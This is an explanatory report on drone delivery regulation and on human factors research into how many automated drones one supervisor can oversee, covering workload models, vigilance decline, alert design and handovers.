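A safety target set per flight hour also allows more deaths as flight hours increase. If each delivery took six minutes, Zipline and Uber's goal of one million drone deliveries a day would mean about 36.5 million flight hours a year. A service of that size could kill up to 36 people on the ground each year and still meet SORA's target. The target is an upper limit, not a forecast, and EASA chose it so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. But a rate that seems strict for a small service may not satisfy the public at that scale.

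### Does the EU AI Act require a human supervisor?

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, including by overriding or stopping them. This requirement does not apply directly to delivery drones.

Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. The Act's own requirements for high-risk systems apply to products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts. For products covered by Section B, lawmakers left most requirements to the rules for each industry. Section B includes the EU's main aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them.

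The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 still does not apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The few articles that do apply cover classification, real-world testing, changes to other laws and some final provisions.

The EU AI Act can still influence drone law indirectly. Under a provision in *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that has applied since 27 July 2026, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, "into account" when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The provision covers rules made under Articles 57 and 58 of the aviation law. The Commission based its operating rules for drones on Article 57, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which sets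 product requirements for drones, is partly based on Article 58. The next time the Commission changes either set of rules to deal with AI, it will have to consider human oversight.

"Take into account" is a loose instruction. According to the 2026 amendment's introduction, the Commission should do so in light of aviation's technical features and without interfering with existing aviation authorities. Industry rules are also expected to include equivalent requirements "in due course", with no deadline for drones. The Act's high-risk rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, but Article 14 will not take effect for drones on that date.

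Much will depend on which software counts as a safety component. The 2026 amendment limits the term to systems intended by the developer to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. That would include software that detects and avoids helicopters, but not software that only shortens delivery times, even though it might send more drones over a busy road.

Even a close copy of Article 14 would not necessarily require a person to watch every flight, because the Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Commission could reasonably decide that one person with a well-tested command to land or recall the fleet is enough oversight. It could also require the workload check that SORA reserves for SAIL VI, which would improve safety more than a general statement that a human must be in control.

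### How other countries handle it

**The United Kingdom** kept the EU's drone regulation when it left the EU and has since adapted it. Operators need the CAA's authorisation to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. A UK version of SORA took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025), and the CAA published new competence standards for remote pilots with it. The rules set no general ratio of drones to pilots, so operators have to justify theirs in their applications.

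**Ireland**, where Manna is based, applies EU law directly. The Irish Aviation Authority has given Manna a light UAS operator certificate, an EU approval for companies with a mature safety organisation. A holder can approve its own new operations within limits that the regulator sets. If those limits allow a different supervision ratio, the company makes the first judgement about its own staffing, much as it would under the proposed Part 108, but under the EU certificate the regulator has already examined its safety organisation.

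**Canada** has allowed some lower-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case approval since 4 November 2025. The flights must be in uncontrolled airspace, away from densely populated areas. The pilot needs a new certificate for Level 1 Complex operations, which requires ground school, an exam and a flight review, and the company needs an operator certificate. A company that wants to deliver in an ordinary suburb still needs a special flight operations certificate, which Transport Canada grants case by case.

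Canada is also unusually specific about supervision. A pilot needs a special certificate to operate more than five drones at once. The rules also forbid a pilot to operate an autonomous drone, or any other drone that the pilot can't take control of immediately. The second rule could be harder for a delivery company to meet. Wing's pilots can order a drone to land but can't steer it, so Transport Canada would have to decide whether choosing from a menu of commands counts as taking control.

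**Australia**, where Wing has delivered to homes since 2019, allows one drone per pilot by default, but the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) can approve more. A commercial operator flying beyond sight needs an operator's certificate and CASA's approval, and its pilots need a remote pilot licence. An unattended delivery flight would also be beyond sight, so it would need CASA's approval first.

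**China**, where Meituan delivers meals by drone, relies more on licences. Under national regulations that took effect in January 2024, anyone operating a drone above the "light" class, which has a take-off weight limit of 7 kg, needs a licence from the civil aviation authority. A company using anything larger than a "micro" drone needs an operating certificate.

**Rwanda** adopted performance-based drone rules in 2018, after Zipline began delivering blood there in 2016. The government sets the level of safety a mission must meet, and the operator proposes how to achieve it. This suited a country with one large medical delivery service and a strong reason to get it flying. It also requires the regulator to understand the operator's technology well enough to reject a weak proposal.

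### A role, a number or a safety outcome

| Place | Who supervises | Drones per supervisor | Qualification | Flight with no one able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including Ireland | A remote pilot, unless the operation is autonomous | No general figure | Set by the authorisation | Possible with approval |
| United Kingdom | As in the EU | No general figure | CAA competence standards | Possible with approval |
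| Canada | A pilot who can take control immediately | More than five needs a special certificate | Level 1 Complex certificate on the routine path | Forbidden by the general rules |
| Australia | A remote pilot working for a certified operator | One, unless CASA approves more | Remote pilot licence | Only with approval |
| China | A licensed operator, for drones above the light class | No figure in the 2024 regulations | Licence from the aviation authority | No general permission |

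These systems differ on what the law should specify. Canada and China emphasize having a qualified person in charge of the drone. Canada and Australia also set a numerical threshold at which a company must ask for special permission. European regulators and Rwanda focus more on the safety outcome and let the operator propose how to achieve it.

Requiring a supervisor doesn't ensure that they have time to notice a failing drone. A set number of drones per supervisor is easy to check, and is more defensible as a trigger for closer review than as an absolute limit. But five drones that need frequent decisions could be harder to supervise than 30 that rarely do. A safety target can allow for that difference, and is the only one of these approaches that could justify removing the supervisor altogether.

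The target's value depends on the evidence behind it, and SORA currently requires too little evidence about supervisors. EASA could fix much of this without setting a maximum number of drones per supervisor. It could require the workload check, including a simulated emergency that affects many drones at once, at every SAIL whenever one person supervises more than one drone.

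## How many drones can one person supervise?

Estimates from studies range from about five drones per person to more than 100. The number depends mostly on how often each drone needs help, how long the help takes and how many drones need it at once. Researchers have hardly tested what happens when many delivery drones have problems at the same time, which is the situation most likely to overwhelm a supervisor.

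### A first estimate

The simplest estimate comes from research on people who control several robots. Suppose a drone can fly for 20 minutes before it needs attention (its neglect time), and the supervisor then spends 30 seconds on it (the interaction time). During those 20 minutes, the supervisor has time to spend 30 seconds on each of 40 other drones. Adding the original drone gives the total, which researchers call the fan-out:

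fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 1,200 ÷ 30 + 1 = 41 drones.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes fan-out as an estimate of the maximum number of drones one person can control. The figure of 41 drones is a maximum because it assumes that the supervisor never rests and that the drones need help one at a time, in perfect rotation.

In practice, several drones can have problems at once. If the gaps between problems and the time each problem takes vary at random around the same averages, some drones have to wait while the supervisor deals with others. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is 23 seconds with 20 drones and about 2 minutes 20 seconds with 41. A two-minute wait hardly matters for a drone hovering over a blocked garden with plenty of battery, but in the earlier example of a helicopter three kilometres away, the supervisor had only about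 26 seconds.

The formula also leaves out the time a drone may be in trouble before the supervisor notices, because it counts only the time the supervisor spends on the drone. If finding the right drone and working out what is wrong takes another 30 seconds, the interaction time doubles to a minute and the fan-out falls to 21.

### Rare problems that arrive together

A drone that needed help every 20 minutes would have a problem on every third or fourth six-minute trip, and no company could run a delivery service that way. Suppose instead that each drone needs one minute of attention per 100 flight hours. The fan-out formula now gives about 6,000 drones, which nobody should take seriously. With a more realistic 40 drones in the air, the supervisor's work in an average hour is

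40 flight hours × 1 minute ÷ 100 flight hours = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds.

If a thunderstorm reaches all 40 drones at once and each needs a minute of individual attention, the supervisor has 40 minutes of work. On six-minute trips, most of the drones will have landed or crashed before the supervisor gets to them. As in the earlier example of jamming, a single command that safely paused the whole fleet would reduce this to one decision.

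The command has to affect drones that are already flying. Wing's pause button doesn't affect those drones, so it would help only if the supervisor pressed it before the storm arrived. A command to hold would not be enough if the batteries ran out before the storm passed.

### A model of mental effort

Counting the minutes a pilot spends on tasks leaves out the effort of watching drones that need no intervention. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, estimates that effort in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) for one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones.

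The team first reviewed about 100 earlier papers. Most described simulator experiments with two to 20 vehicles and relied heavily on participants' own ratings of their workload. Few measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and none involved flying real drones on missions like those that companies plan. ASSURE planned its own experiment with human participants but dropped it in September 2021, partly because no suitable system was available, and did more computer modelling instead.

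The modelling software, which the US Army developed, adds up the mental demands of a person's tasks. In its standard form, every extra drone adds the same amount of workload, so watching 100 drones is 100 times as demanding as watching one. The team found this implausible, since people can scan a crowded screen without studying every item on it, and replaced the straight line with a logarithm. Adams and colleagues, who later used the same approach for Wing, write it as

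w = a(1 + r ln n),

where *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* sets how quickly workload grows. With *r* = 0.5, the value they chose, each doubling of the fleet adds about 35% of *a*. Watching 29 drones is then 2.7 times as demanding as watching one, and watching 76 is 3.2 times as demanding.

ASSURE ran its model 8,875 times for ordinary flights. The number of drones and the number launched at once had the largest effects on workload, although most effects were small. The effect of the number of drones was expected, because the formula already makes workload rise with it. The lengths of shifts and breaks made no significant difference, but the model's supervisor did not perform worse as a shift went on, so this result does not justify giving real supervisors fewer breaks.

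In the simulated emergencies, the workload rose when the supervisor had to deal with a lost link or a mid-air collision alone. It barely rose in the best case, where the supervisor immediately handed the affected drones to a specialist who dealt only with unexpected events. An emergency that closed part of the airspace lowered the workload, because the supervisor grounded some drones and had fewer left to watch. The team also programmed the workload to drop by 10% when the supervisor's mind wandered. A low workload can therefore mean that everything is fine, that some drones have had to land or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

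The model never included two emergencies at the same time, so it can't show how many drones one person could handle in a storm. Even faults that occur one at a time could keep people busy. Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, most of which the drone would resolve itself. In a fleet of 7,000 drones, that is about 1,000 events a day.

### Six Wing pilots and up to 96 drones

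An experiment published in August 2024 is the closest thing to a direct test with people. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who had also worked on the ASSURE study, led it in collaboration with Wing. Six of Wing's pilots used the company's delivery software, connected to a simulator, to supervise flights over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas. The pilots were all men, aged 28 to 45, who had been in the job for between one month and four and a half years. The researchers discarded a seventh pilot's results because they had set up the simulator incorrectly for him.

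Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. The first had about 25 to 30 drones in the air at a time, with 10 launch sites for half the pilots and 24 for the others. The second had 24 launch sites for all the pilots, and the researchers aimed for 80 to 100 drones in the air. The average was 90 in the first week of the experiment but 62 in the second, and they couldn't find out why.

Every session had the same six ten-minute parts. The second included an encounter with one crewed aircraft, the fourth an encounter with two, and the sixth bad weather. The other three were ordinary flying. The pilots wore a heart-rate strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and muscle sensors on their forearms. Software turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload and less than 20 as underload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered three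 situation-awareness questions in each part.

| | Fewer drones, 10 launch sites | Fewer drones, 24 launch sites | More drones, 24 launch sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from the sensors | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Workload in the pilots' own ratings | 24 | 21 | 18 |
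| Correct awareness answers | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The sensors showed the same normal workload in every condition, and the pilots rated the session with more drones as easier. The average score never approached overload.

The eye-tracking data helps explain this. About half of the pilots' glances went to the display of crewed aircraft, and a fifth to Wing's map of its own drones. With more drones in the air, they looked at Wing's map slightly less. Their time looking at that map, divided equally among the drones, came to about 24 seconds per drone per hour in the first session and less than eight in the second. The pilots were mostly watching the surrounding airspace, which stayed the same size, and leaving the drones to the software.

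### Why the model predicted overload

The model had predicted overload in all three conditions, with workload about three times what the sensors later measured. For the encounter with two crewed aircraft and the larger number of drones, it predicted a workload of 119, which is above the maximum on the sensors' scale.

The researchers blame the limits of the modelling software and the lack of good models of workload in this kind of job. The formula also assumes that pilots monitor by searching across all the drones, which their eye movements don't support. The researchers based the growth rate, *r* = 0.5, on the ASSURE work and on military trials with robots, and didn't measure it in delivery pilots. The model also treated two approaching aircraft as independent tasks and added their demands. In the sessions with fewer drones, the two aircraft were close enough for the pilots to check both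 at once. In the session with more drones, they were far apart, but the pilots' average workload during that part was still the lowest of the session.

A rough calculation shows that the growth rate was far too high. If 29 drones are 2.7 times as demanding as one, a predicted workload of 78 implies a workload of about 29 for a single drone. The sensors measured about that workload with 29 drones and also with 76. Some of the predicted workload came from other tasks, so the match is partly luck, but setting *r* to zero would have fitted these results much better than 0.5. ASSURE's estimates for 100 drones use a similar formula, so there is good reason to doubt them too.

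### The missed weather report

The awareness scores of over 92% are less reassuring than they look because most of the questions were easy. For two of the three, pilots had to say whether they expected to change the system's status, or expected its operability to change, in the next few minutes. The right answer was nearly always no. For the third, they had to identify the crewed aircraft that was behaving most erratically, and during ordinary flying the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display. The pilots got every question right during ordinary flying and during the encounter with a single aircraft.

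The bad weather was the only event that required the pilots to act. Just over two minutes into that part, a new report of strong wind appeared in the corner of the screen, and the pilots should have paused the service. In the first session, four of the six had not paused it when the researchers asked their next question, more than two minutes after the report appeared. Three still had not paused it by the final question, more than five and a half minutes after the report appeared. So only five of the pilots' 12 answers to the questions that depended on noticing the weather were correct.

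Most of them knew roughly when to expect a new report. They did better in the second session, probably because they had learned what to look for. The researchers' plain-text report was also easy to overlook, so Wing's pilots would probably miss bad weather less often at work than these results suggest. But the results show that a pilot can have a comfortable workload and an excellent awareness score and still miss bad weather.

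A missed report also does more harm when more drones are flying, even if the pilot is no more likely to miss it. With 29 drones in the air and six-minute trips, about 27 more take off into the wind during a delay of five and a half minutes. With 76 in the air, about 70 more do.

### Did the experiment debunk the old theory?

Judging by Adams and colleagues' results, an experienced Wing pilot can probably watch 60 to 90 drones for an hour without being any busier than with 30, as long as the automation works. This counts against any rule that treats the supervision ratio as a direct measure of workload. But the experiment can't support their broader claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones makes a pilot perform worse.

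Every pilot did the session with more drones second, after an hour of practice, which could have hidden an increase in workload caused by the extra drones. Many said that the beginning of the first session had felt harder because they didn't know what to expect, and workload generally fell as it went on. The researchers could have dealt with this by giving half the pilots the larger number of drones first.

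The study also had only six pilots, so it may have missed real differences where it found no significant ones. The researchers did find a small but statistically significant increase in workload with more drones, towards the end of the encounter with two crewed aircraft.

The most serious problem is that the extra drones gave the pilots almost nothing extra to do. The planned events did not include a drone breaking down. The researchers left out the "land now" command, which pilots rarely use, and designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that nobody would need to pause the service. The bad weather required the same single action however many drones were flying. A fair test of whether the number of drones matters has to include work that increases with that number, such as faults that the pilot must handle one at a time.

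Wing also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it provided the pilots, the software and the site. To their credit, the researchers published enough detail for readers to find these weaknesses. They planned a second phase to vary factors they did expect to affect pilots, such as the area's size and geographic variety, but they do not appear to have published any results from it.

### One commander and 100 robots

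OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, involved some of the difficulties missing from the Wing experiment. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the answer is yes. In the programme's final exercise, in November 2021, one person wearing a virtual-reality headset commanded flying and ground robots as they searched a mock town at an army base. On the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots, plus dozens of simulated ones.

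The commander's workload exceeded the overload threshold in about 3% of the estimates, spread over eight of the 12 shifts with data. Adams said this happened frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time" (Oregon State University, 2024). The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, which may be tolerable in an exercise that lasts for hours but is longer than Zipline's median delivery flight.

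On the day important visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch everything at once and keep as many robots moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16% of the 35 minutes the visitors were there, and for about 5% of the rest of the shift. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the team had switched to about 30 simulated robots but the communications network kept failing, so repairing the system was evidently harder than running 100 robots when it worked.

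Later in that shift, several drones had problems at once. The wind was gusting at up to 28 mph, and drones of one older model began falling out of the sky almost as soon as the commander launched the mission. The commander's display had lost its connection to the drones, so the commander couldn't receive data or send orders until it was restored. Meanwhile, colleagues were asking for the drones back. The commander started ordering them home about six minutes after the launch, by which time most delivery drones would have finished their trips.

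On better days, the commanders managed so many robots because they rarely dealt with them individually. They gave an order, such as to survey a building, and software chose the robots and planned their routes. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he or she had to select each drone by hand, because the software might have launched real drones instead of simulated ones, which could have endangered people in the launch area. An order to a group takes about as long for 50 robots as for five, but selecting robots one by one takes longer the more there are.

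These results don't transfer easily to a delivery company. There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed the batteries, watched for danger and kept the network running. The workload figures are also less certain than Wing's, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset and the researchers estimated visual workload from a model instead. Most importantly, the mission could succeed even if some robots crashed, whereas a delivery company can't accept a drone falling on a suburb.

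### Why other studies find smaller numbers

In the *FleetScape* study, Xu and colleagues asked six professional drone pilots to supervise up to 15 drones in simulated building inspections, using a mixed-reality headset. The pilots kept good situation awareness with five to 10 drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to problems as they appeared.

The limit is so much lower partly because inspection pilots have more to do. They could redraw a drone's route or take over and fly it by hand, and Wing's pilots can do neither. The study's standard is also higher, because the researchers treat reacting to problems as a sign that a pilot has too many drones, while a delivery supervisor works that way from the start. When a company says one person can supervise 40 drones, it probably doesn't mean that the person knows what each one is doing.

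The number of drones one person can supervise falls further when the drones have to work together in a changing situation. ASSURE also modelled drones that start controlled fires along a ridge to stop a wildfire from spreading. Its model often predicted that the supervisor would be overloaded with only four drones, although the team suspected that this was too pessimistic. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that researchers there have since used a realistic simulation to study whether one person can safely supervise four aircraft at a wildfire.

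Sadler and Brandt, who work on drone control at NASA, give a more careful version of the theory the Wing experiment was supposed to debunk. They say that people have often performed worse when controlling more aircraft, but that the number a person can handle depends largely on the automation and on how much else they have to do. The Wing results fit this well, since the pilots had excellent automation and very little else to do.

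### Sharing a fleet between supervisors

Instead of assigning each drone to one person, a company can have a group of operators manage many drones together, an arrangement NASA has studied. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations* (Smith, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) examines the work involved. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (2022) describes an experiment on whether automation can help such operators manage their workload when deliveries go wrong.

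In the queueing model from the fan-out example, drones get help sooner when supervisors share them. If two supervisors have 20 drones each, a drone that needs help waits 23 seconds on average. If either supervisor can help any of the 40 drones, the average wait falls to about eight seconds, because a drone waits only when both supervisors are busy. The ratio is 1:20 in both cases, so a regulator who knew only the ratio would miss this difference.

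Sharing works only if the supervisors know who is dealing with what. Two supervisors could be worse than one if each assumes the other has seen an alert. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders ran the swarm together, and neither could see an order the other was preparing until it had gone out. They managed by splitting the town and talking to each other. Splitting the area reduces confusion but loses some of the benefit of sharing, since one person may be idle while the other has a queue.

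ASSURE favours a different division of labour, in which a specialist takes over unexpected events from supervisors across a large region. This would let the supervisors keep watching their other drones while someone with more practice handled the fault. It should work well for single breakdowns, but in a storm all the supervisors would hand over their drones to the same specialist at once.

Sharing a fleet equally doesn't solve that problem either. If 40 drones each need a minute of attention, two supervisors working perfectly together will still take 20 minutes.

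## Do supervisors notice when the automation fails?

Supervisors have too little to do on most shifts, although a storm can give one supervisor forty problems at once. With 20 drones in the air on six-minute trips, a supervisor oversees 200 trips an hour. If one trip in 10,000 needs a person to step in, the supervisor steps in about once every 50 hours, or once in a long working week, and only monitors the rest of the time.

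In experiments, people doing quiet monitoring tasks start to miss things within an hour or two, and sometimes within 15 minutes. Most participants were students or soldiers doing military tasks, so the results suggest that delivery supervisors have this problem too, but are less reliable for estimating how large it is.

### Attention, trust and practice

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, published tests in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, says that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and that it is more likely when a task demands little and the events are rare.

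People can also stop checking because they trust the automation, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers missed many more of the software's failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they noticed failures easily. Wing's pilots are closer to the volunteers with several tasks, since they spend about half their glances on other people's aircraft.

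Supervisors who check reliable software less often may be making a sensible choice, so "complacency" is a harsh word for it. If the software has been right on 9,999 trips, checking it again uses attention that might be more useful elsewhere. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a research review, describes the extreme case, in which people supervising systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

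The third difficulty is lack of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, and with fewer chances to practise them. The usual example is airline pilots losing their manual flying skill. That loss matters less for Wing's pilots, who have no joysticks, but they still have to work out what is wrong and choose a response, and one real case a week gives them little practice.

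### Hours in front of a simulated fleet

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, put 22 US soldiers in a drone simulator for four hours, with a 15-minute break in the middle. The soldiers watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. In the quiet half, with four events a minute, they responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. In the busy half, with 19 events a minute, they averaged about 91% with no clear decline.

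Their average response time across both halves rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.28 seconds in the third 15 minutes. An extra quarter of a second hardly matters to a delivery drone, but it does matter if a supervisor misses 20 events in 100 instead of eight. The result calls for some caution because the decline in accuracy in the quiet half only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in a second session accuracy fell in the busy half too.

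Even the quiet half was much busier than drone delivery. At four events a minute, the soldiers would have seen 12,000 events in 50 hours, while a delivery supervisor would see one. That one event is probably harder to catch because it is so rare. But a delivery supervisor usually gets an alert, whereas the soldiers had to spot each change themselves.

In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours and checked the advice that software gave on pictures the drones sent back. In the harder task, they had 20 seconds to judge whether the software had correctly distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

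With the poorer advice, the students' accuracy on this task held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The researchers suggest the students made a final effort because they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes. With the better advice, accuracy fell less and for a shorter time. After 45 minutes, both groups left more pictures unopened.

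In the harder task, the students followed the software's advice less as time went on, even when it was usually right. Wohleber et al. suggest that they stopped checking the advice because it felt like one more task. A tired or bored supervisor might therefore ignore a good recommendation as well as trust a bad one.

A comfortable workload did not protect the students, who rated theirs at only about 36 out of 100. The Wing pilots in the experiment by Adams and colleagues also had a comfortable workload, but their one-hour sessions may have been too short to show a decline that begins after 45 minutes.

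Some people cope with boredom better than others. MIT News describes an experiment in which participants monitored four simulated drones for four hours while researchers filmed them to see when they looked away. The drones needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants spent almost half the time distracted. The top scorer paid the most attention, but others did well by deliberately switching between the screen and something else. Reaction times to system-generated events generally got shorter over the four hours, even as attention wandered, which is mildly encouraging for a job that depends on responding to alerts.

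Adding drones is not a good remedy for boredom, although the soldiers' steadier accuracy in the busy half seems to suggest it could be. Extra drones that need no help do not make the job more engaging, and those that do need help divide the supervisor's attention. In their inspection study, Xu and colleagues paused the simulation to ask pilots how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop in the next minute. The pilots' average score fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15.

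### What working pilots noticed before the system did

The best evidence that human monitoring can catch real faults comes from interviews with nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them from the Royal Air Force. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues asked each pilot to describe one occasion when they had stepped in unprompted and one when the system had prompted them. Of the nine unprompted interventions, three were for bad weather, three were for a failure the system had not yet reported, two were to correct a human input error, and one was to avoid other aircraft.

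So supervisors can notice faults before the software reports them. The interviews don't establish how often they do, because the researchers asked only for events that had not ended badly, which excluded cases where a pilot missed a fault and crashed. These pilots also worked in crews, so they had more people to notice a single aircraft behaving oddly than a supervisor with twenty drones would have.

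The pilots said old or incorrect data can look normal, and that they often had to remember earlier readings to see that a value was drifting. Several missed being able to hear an engine or the wind over the wings. One complained that the system "doesn't succinctly show me and loudly tell me" when something has happened.

### Alerts that people can believe

Better alerts could help supervisors notice failures, but they are hard to design when faults are rare. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, and an alert catches 99% of these faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy trips. A supervisor overseeing 200 trips an hour would get about two false alerts an hour and one real alert about every 50 hours. After dismissing 100 false alerts in a row, the supervisor has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have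 to fall to about one trip in 10,000.

An analysis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that automation with less than about 70% reliability was worse than no automation, which is partly why Wohleber et al. chose their two accuracy levels. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but lets real faults get worse before anyone is alerted. Graded alerts, like the blue, yellow and red icons UPS planned for nearby aircraft, are a good compromise because the early stages can direct attention without requiring action.

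After the interviews, Grindley and colleagues recommended displays that show trends as well as current values, warnings when data is out of date, and sound or touch alongside visual signals. These changes are sensible and inexpensive, but the recommendations are based on pilots' accounts rather than a trial showing that a new display helped pilots catch more faults. The researchers found no published work on whether playing aircraft sounds to remote pilots helps them detect errors. A plain alert is easier to justify, given how many Wing pilots missed bad weather reported in a line of text.

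### Rest, rotation and a second person

Rest rules prevent only some kinds of fatigue. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a paper on driving, distinguishes fatigue caused by lack of sleep from fatigue caused by having too much or too little to do. The 14-hour limit on a working day, which Part 108 would keep, addresses lack of sleep but can't do much about a decline that begins in the first hour. The soldiers had to have slept for at least six hours, and their accuracy still fell.

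Professionals have the same difficulty. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, an August 2026 review, reports that controllers, whose shifts regularly exceed six hours, become less alert when traffic is light and respond more slowly when automation handles routine work.

Changing tasks more often is a more promising remedy for boredom. Kelley and colleagues suggest switching tasks at set intervals, but they didn't test this. They instead tested a second task (steering a camera by hand) and short exposure to blue-green light. The results were inconclusive because two of their three groups had only five people. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* lists many methods that other researchers have tried, including meditation, caffeine and video games.

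In the earlier example of 20 drones per person, rotation would double the cost of supervision from 20 to 40 cents per delivery if supervisors alternated 30 minutes at the screen with 30 minutes of no useful work. The increase would be smaller if they spent the time away from the screen reviewing flights or planning routes. Half-hour turns would also mean 27 handovers in a 14-hour day, and supervisors could lose track of a problem at each one.

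A second person can take over if the first falls ill, but it is less clear whether two people notice more problems than one person does. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated cockpit. When the automation failed to point out a problem, the pairs were as likely to miss it as the individuals. Two people reassured by the same screen are not independent checks, so an operator that wants a second check should give the second person a different job, such as watching the weather and the launch sites while the first watches the drones.

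### Practising rare failures

Some evidence suggests that practising rare faults in a simulator helps. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) cites a study in which trained pilots in a simulated lunar landing got better at identifying failures as they saw more of them. Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about overreliance on automation made them less likely to follow its wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems it failed to report. Training therefore seems to help people respond to warnings more than it helps them notice problems without one.

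A trainee who has seen only complete motor failures may not recognise a motor that is slowly getting weaker. Grindley and colleagues recommend practising faults of varying severity so that pilots learn to recognise the signs of a fault as well as a list of emergencies. Operators could also insert simulated faults into normal shifts, as airport security systems do when they show screeners images of bags with fake weapons. This would give supervisors more faults to find and let operators measure how often they find them. The main danger is that a supervisor dismisses a real fault as a test, so supervisors would have to respond to every fault before being told whether it was real.

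Hiring may affect trust as much as training does. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators and found that those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drones as less trustworthy than the others did. As the FAA stops requiring a flying background, companies may hire supervisors who trust the software more. Those supervisors could intervene unnecessarily less often but also miss more faults. The survey didn't test for either effect.

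### Taking over from software, and from a colleague

A person who has been watching passively may struggle to understand a fault and choose a response when the software hands it over. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 experiment, calls this the out-of-the-loop problem. Delivery supervisors usually choose from a short menu instead of taking the controls, which makes the action easier, but they still have to diagnose the fault. In the pilot interviews, working out the cause was more prominent when the system had requested help than when the pilot had stepped in unprompted.

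Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, systematically reviewed research on such handovers for drones. They examined 188 publications and included 52, from fields such as crewed flight, healthcare, shipping and air traffic control. The proposed remedies cover displays, training, the automation itself and how companies organise the work. The reviewers call the literature small and say researchers need to better understand how much these measures would help drone operators, so a company that calls its takeover procedure proven is probably relying on evidence from another industry.

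An early version of the display in Xu and colleagues' study automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. This sped up the takeover, but pilots said they lost track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler. On a delivery display, a close-up of one failing drone could hide another drone's failure.

Supervisors also hand over to each other, often while aircraft are flying. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, Hobbs, a human factors specialist, lists these handovers as an added risk of remote flying. He also worries about people having to switch suddenly from monotony to an emergency, and questions whether control rooms should have comfortable chairs and subdued lighting.

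An experiment in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) suggests handing over a fleet gradually. In its two parts, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and named the colour of the one that had disappeared. People did worse when the number of drones jumped by eight from one clip to the next than when it stayed the same. An increase of two made little difference to accuracy and generally left their workload the same or lower. The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial, since software could often flag a missing drone.

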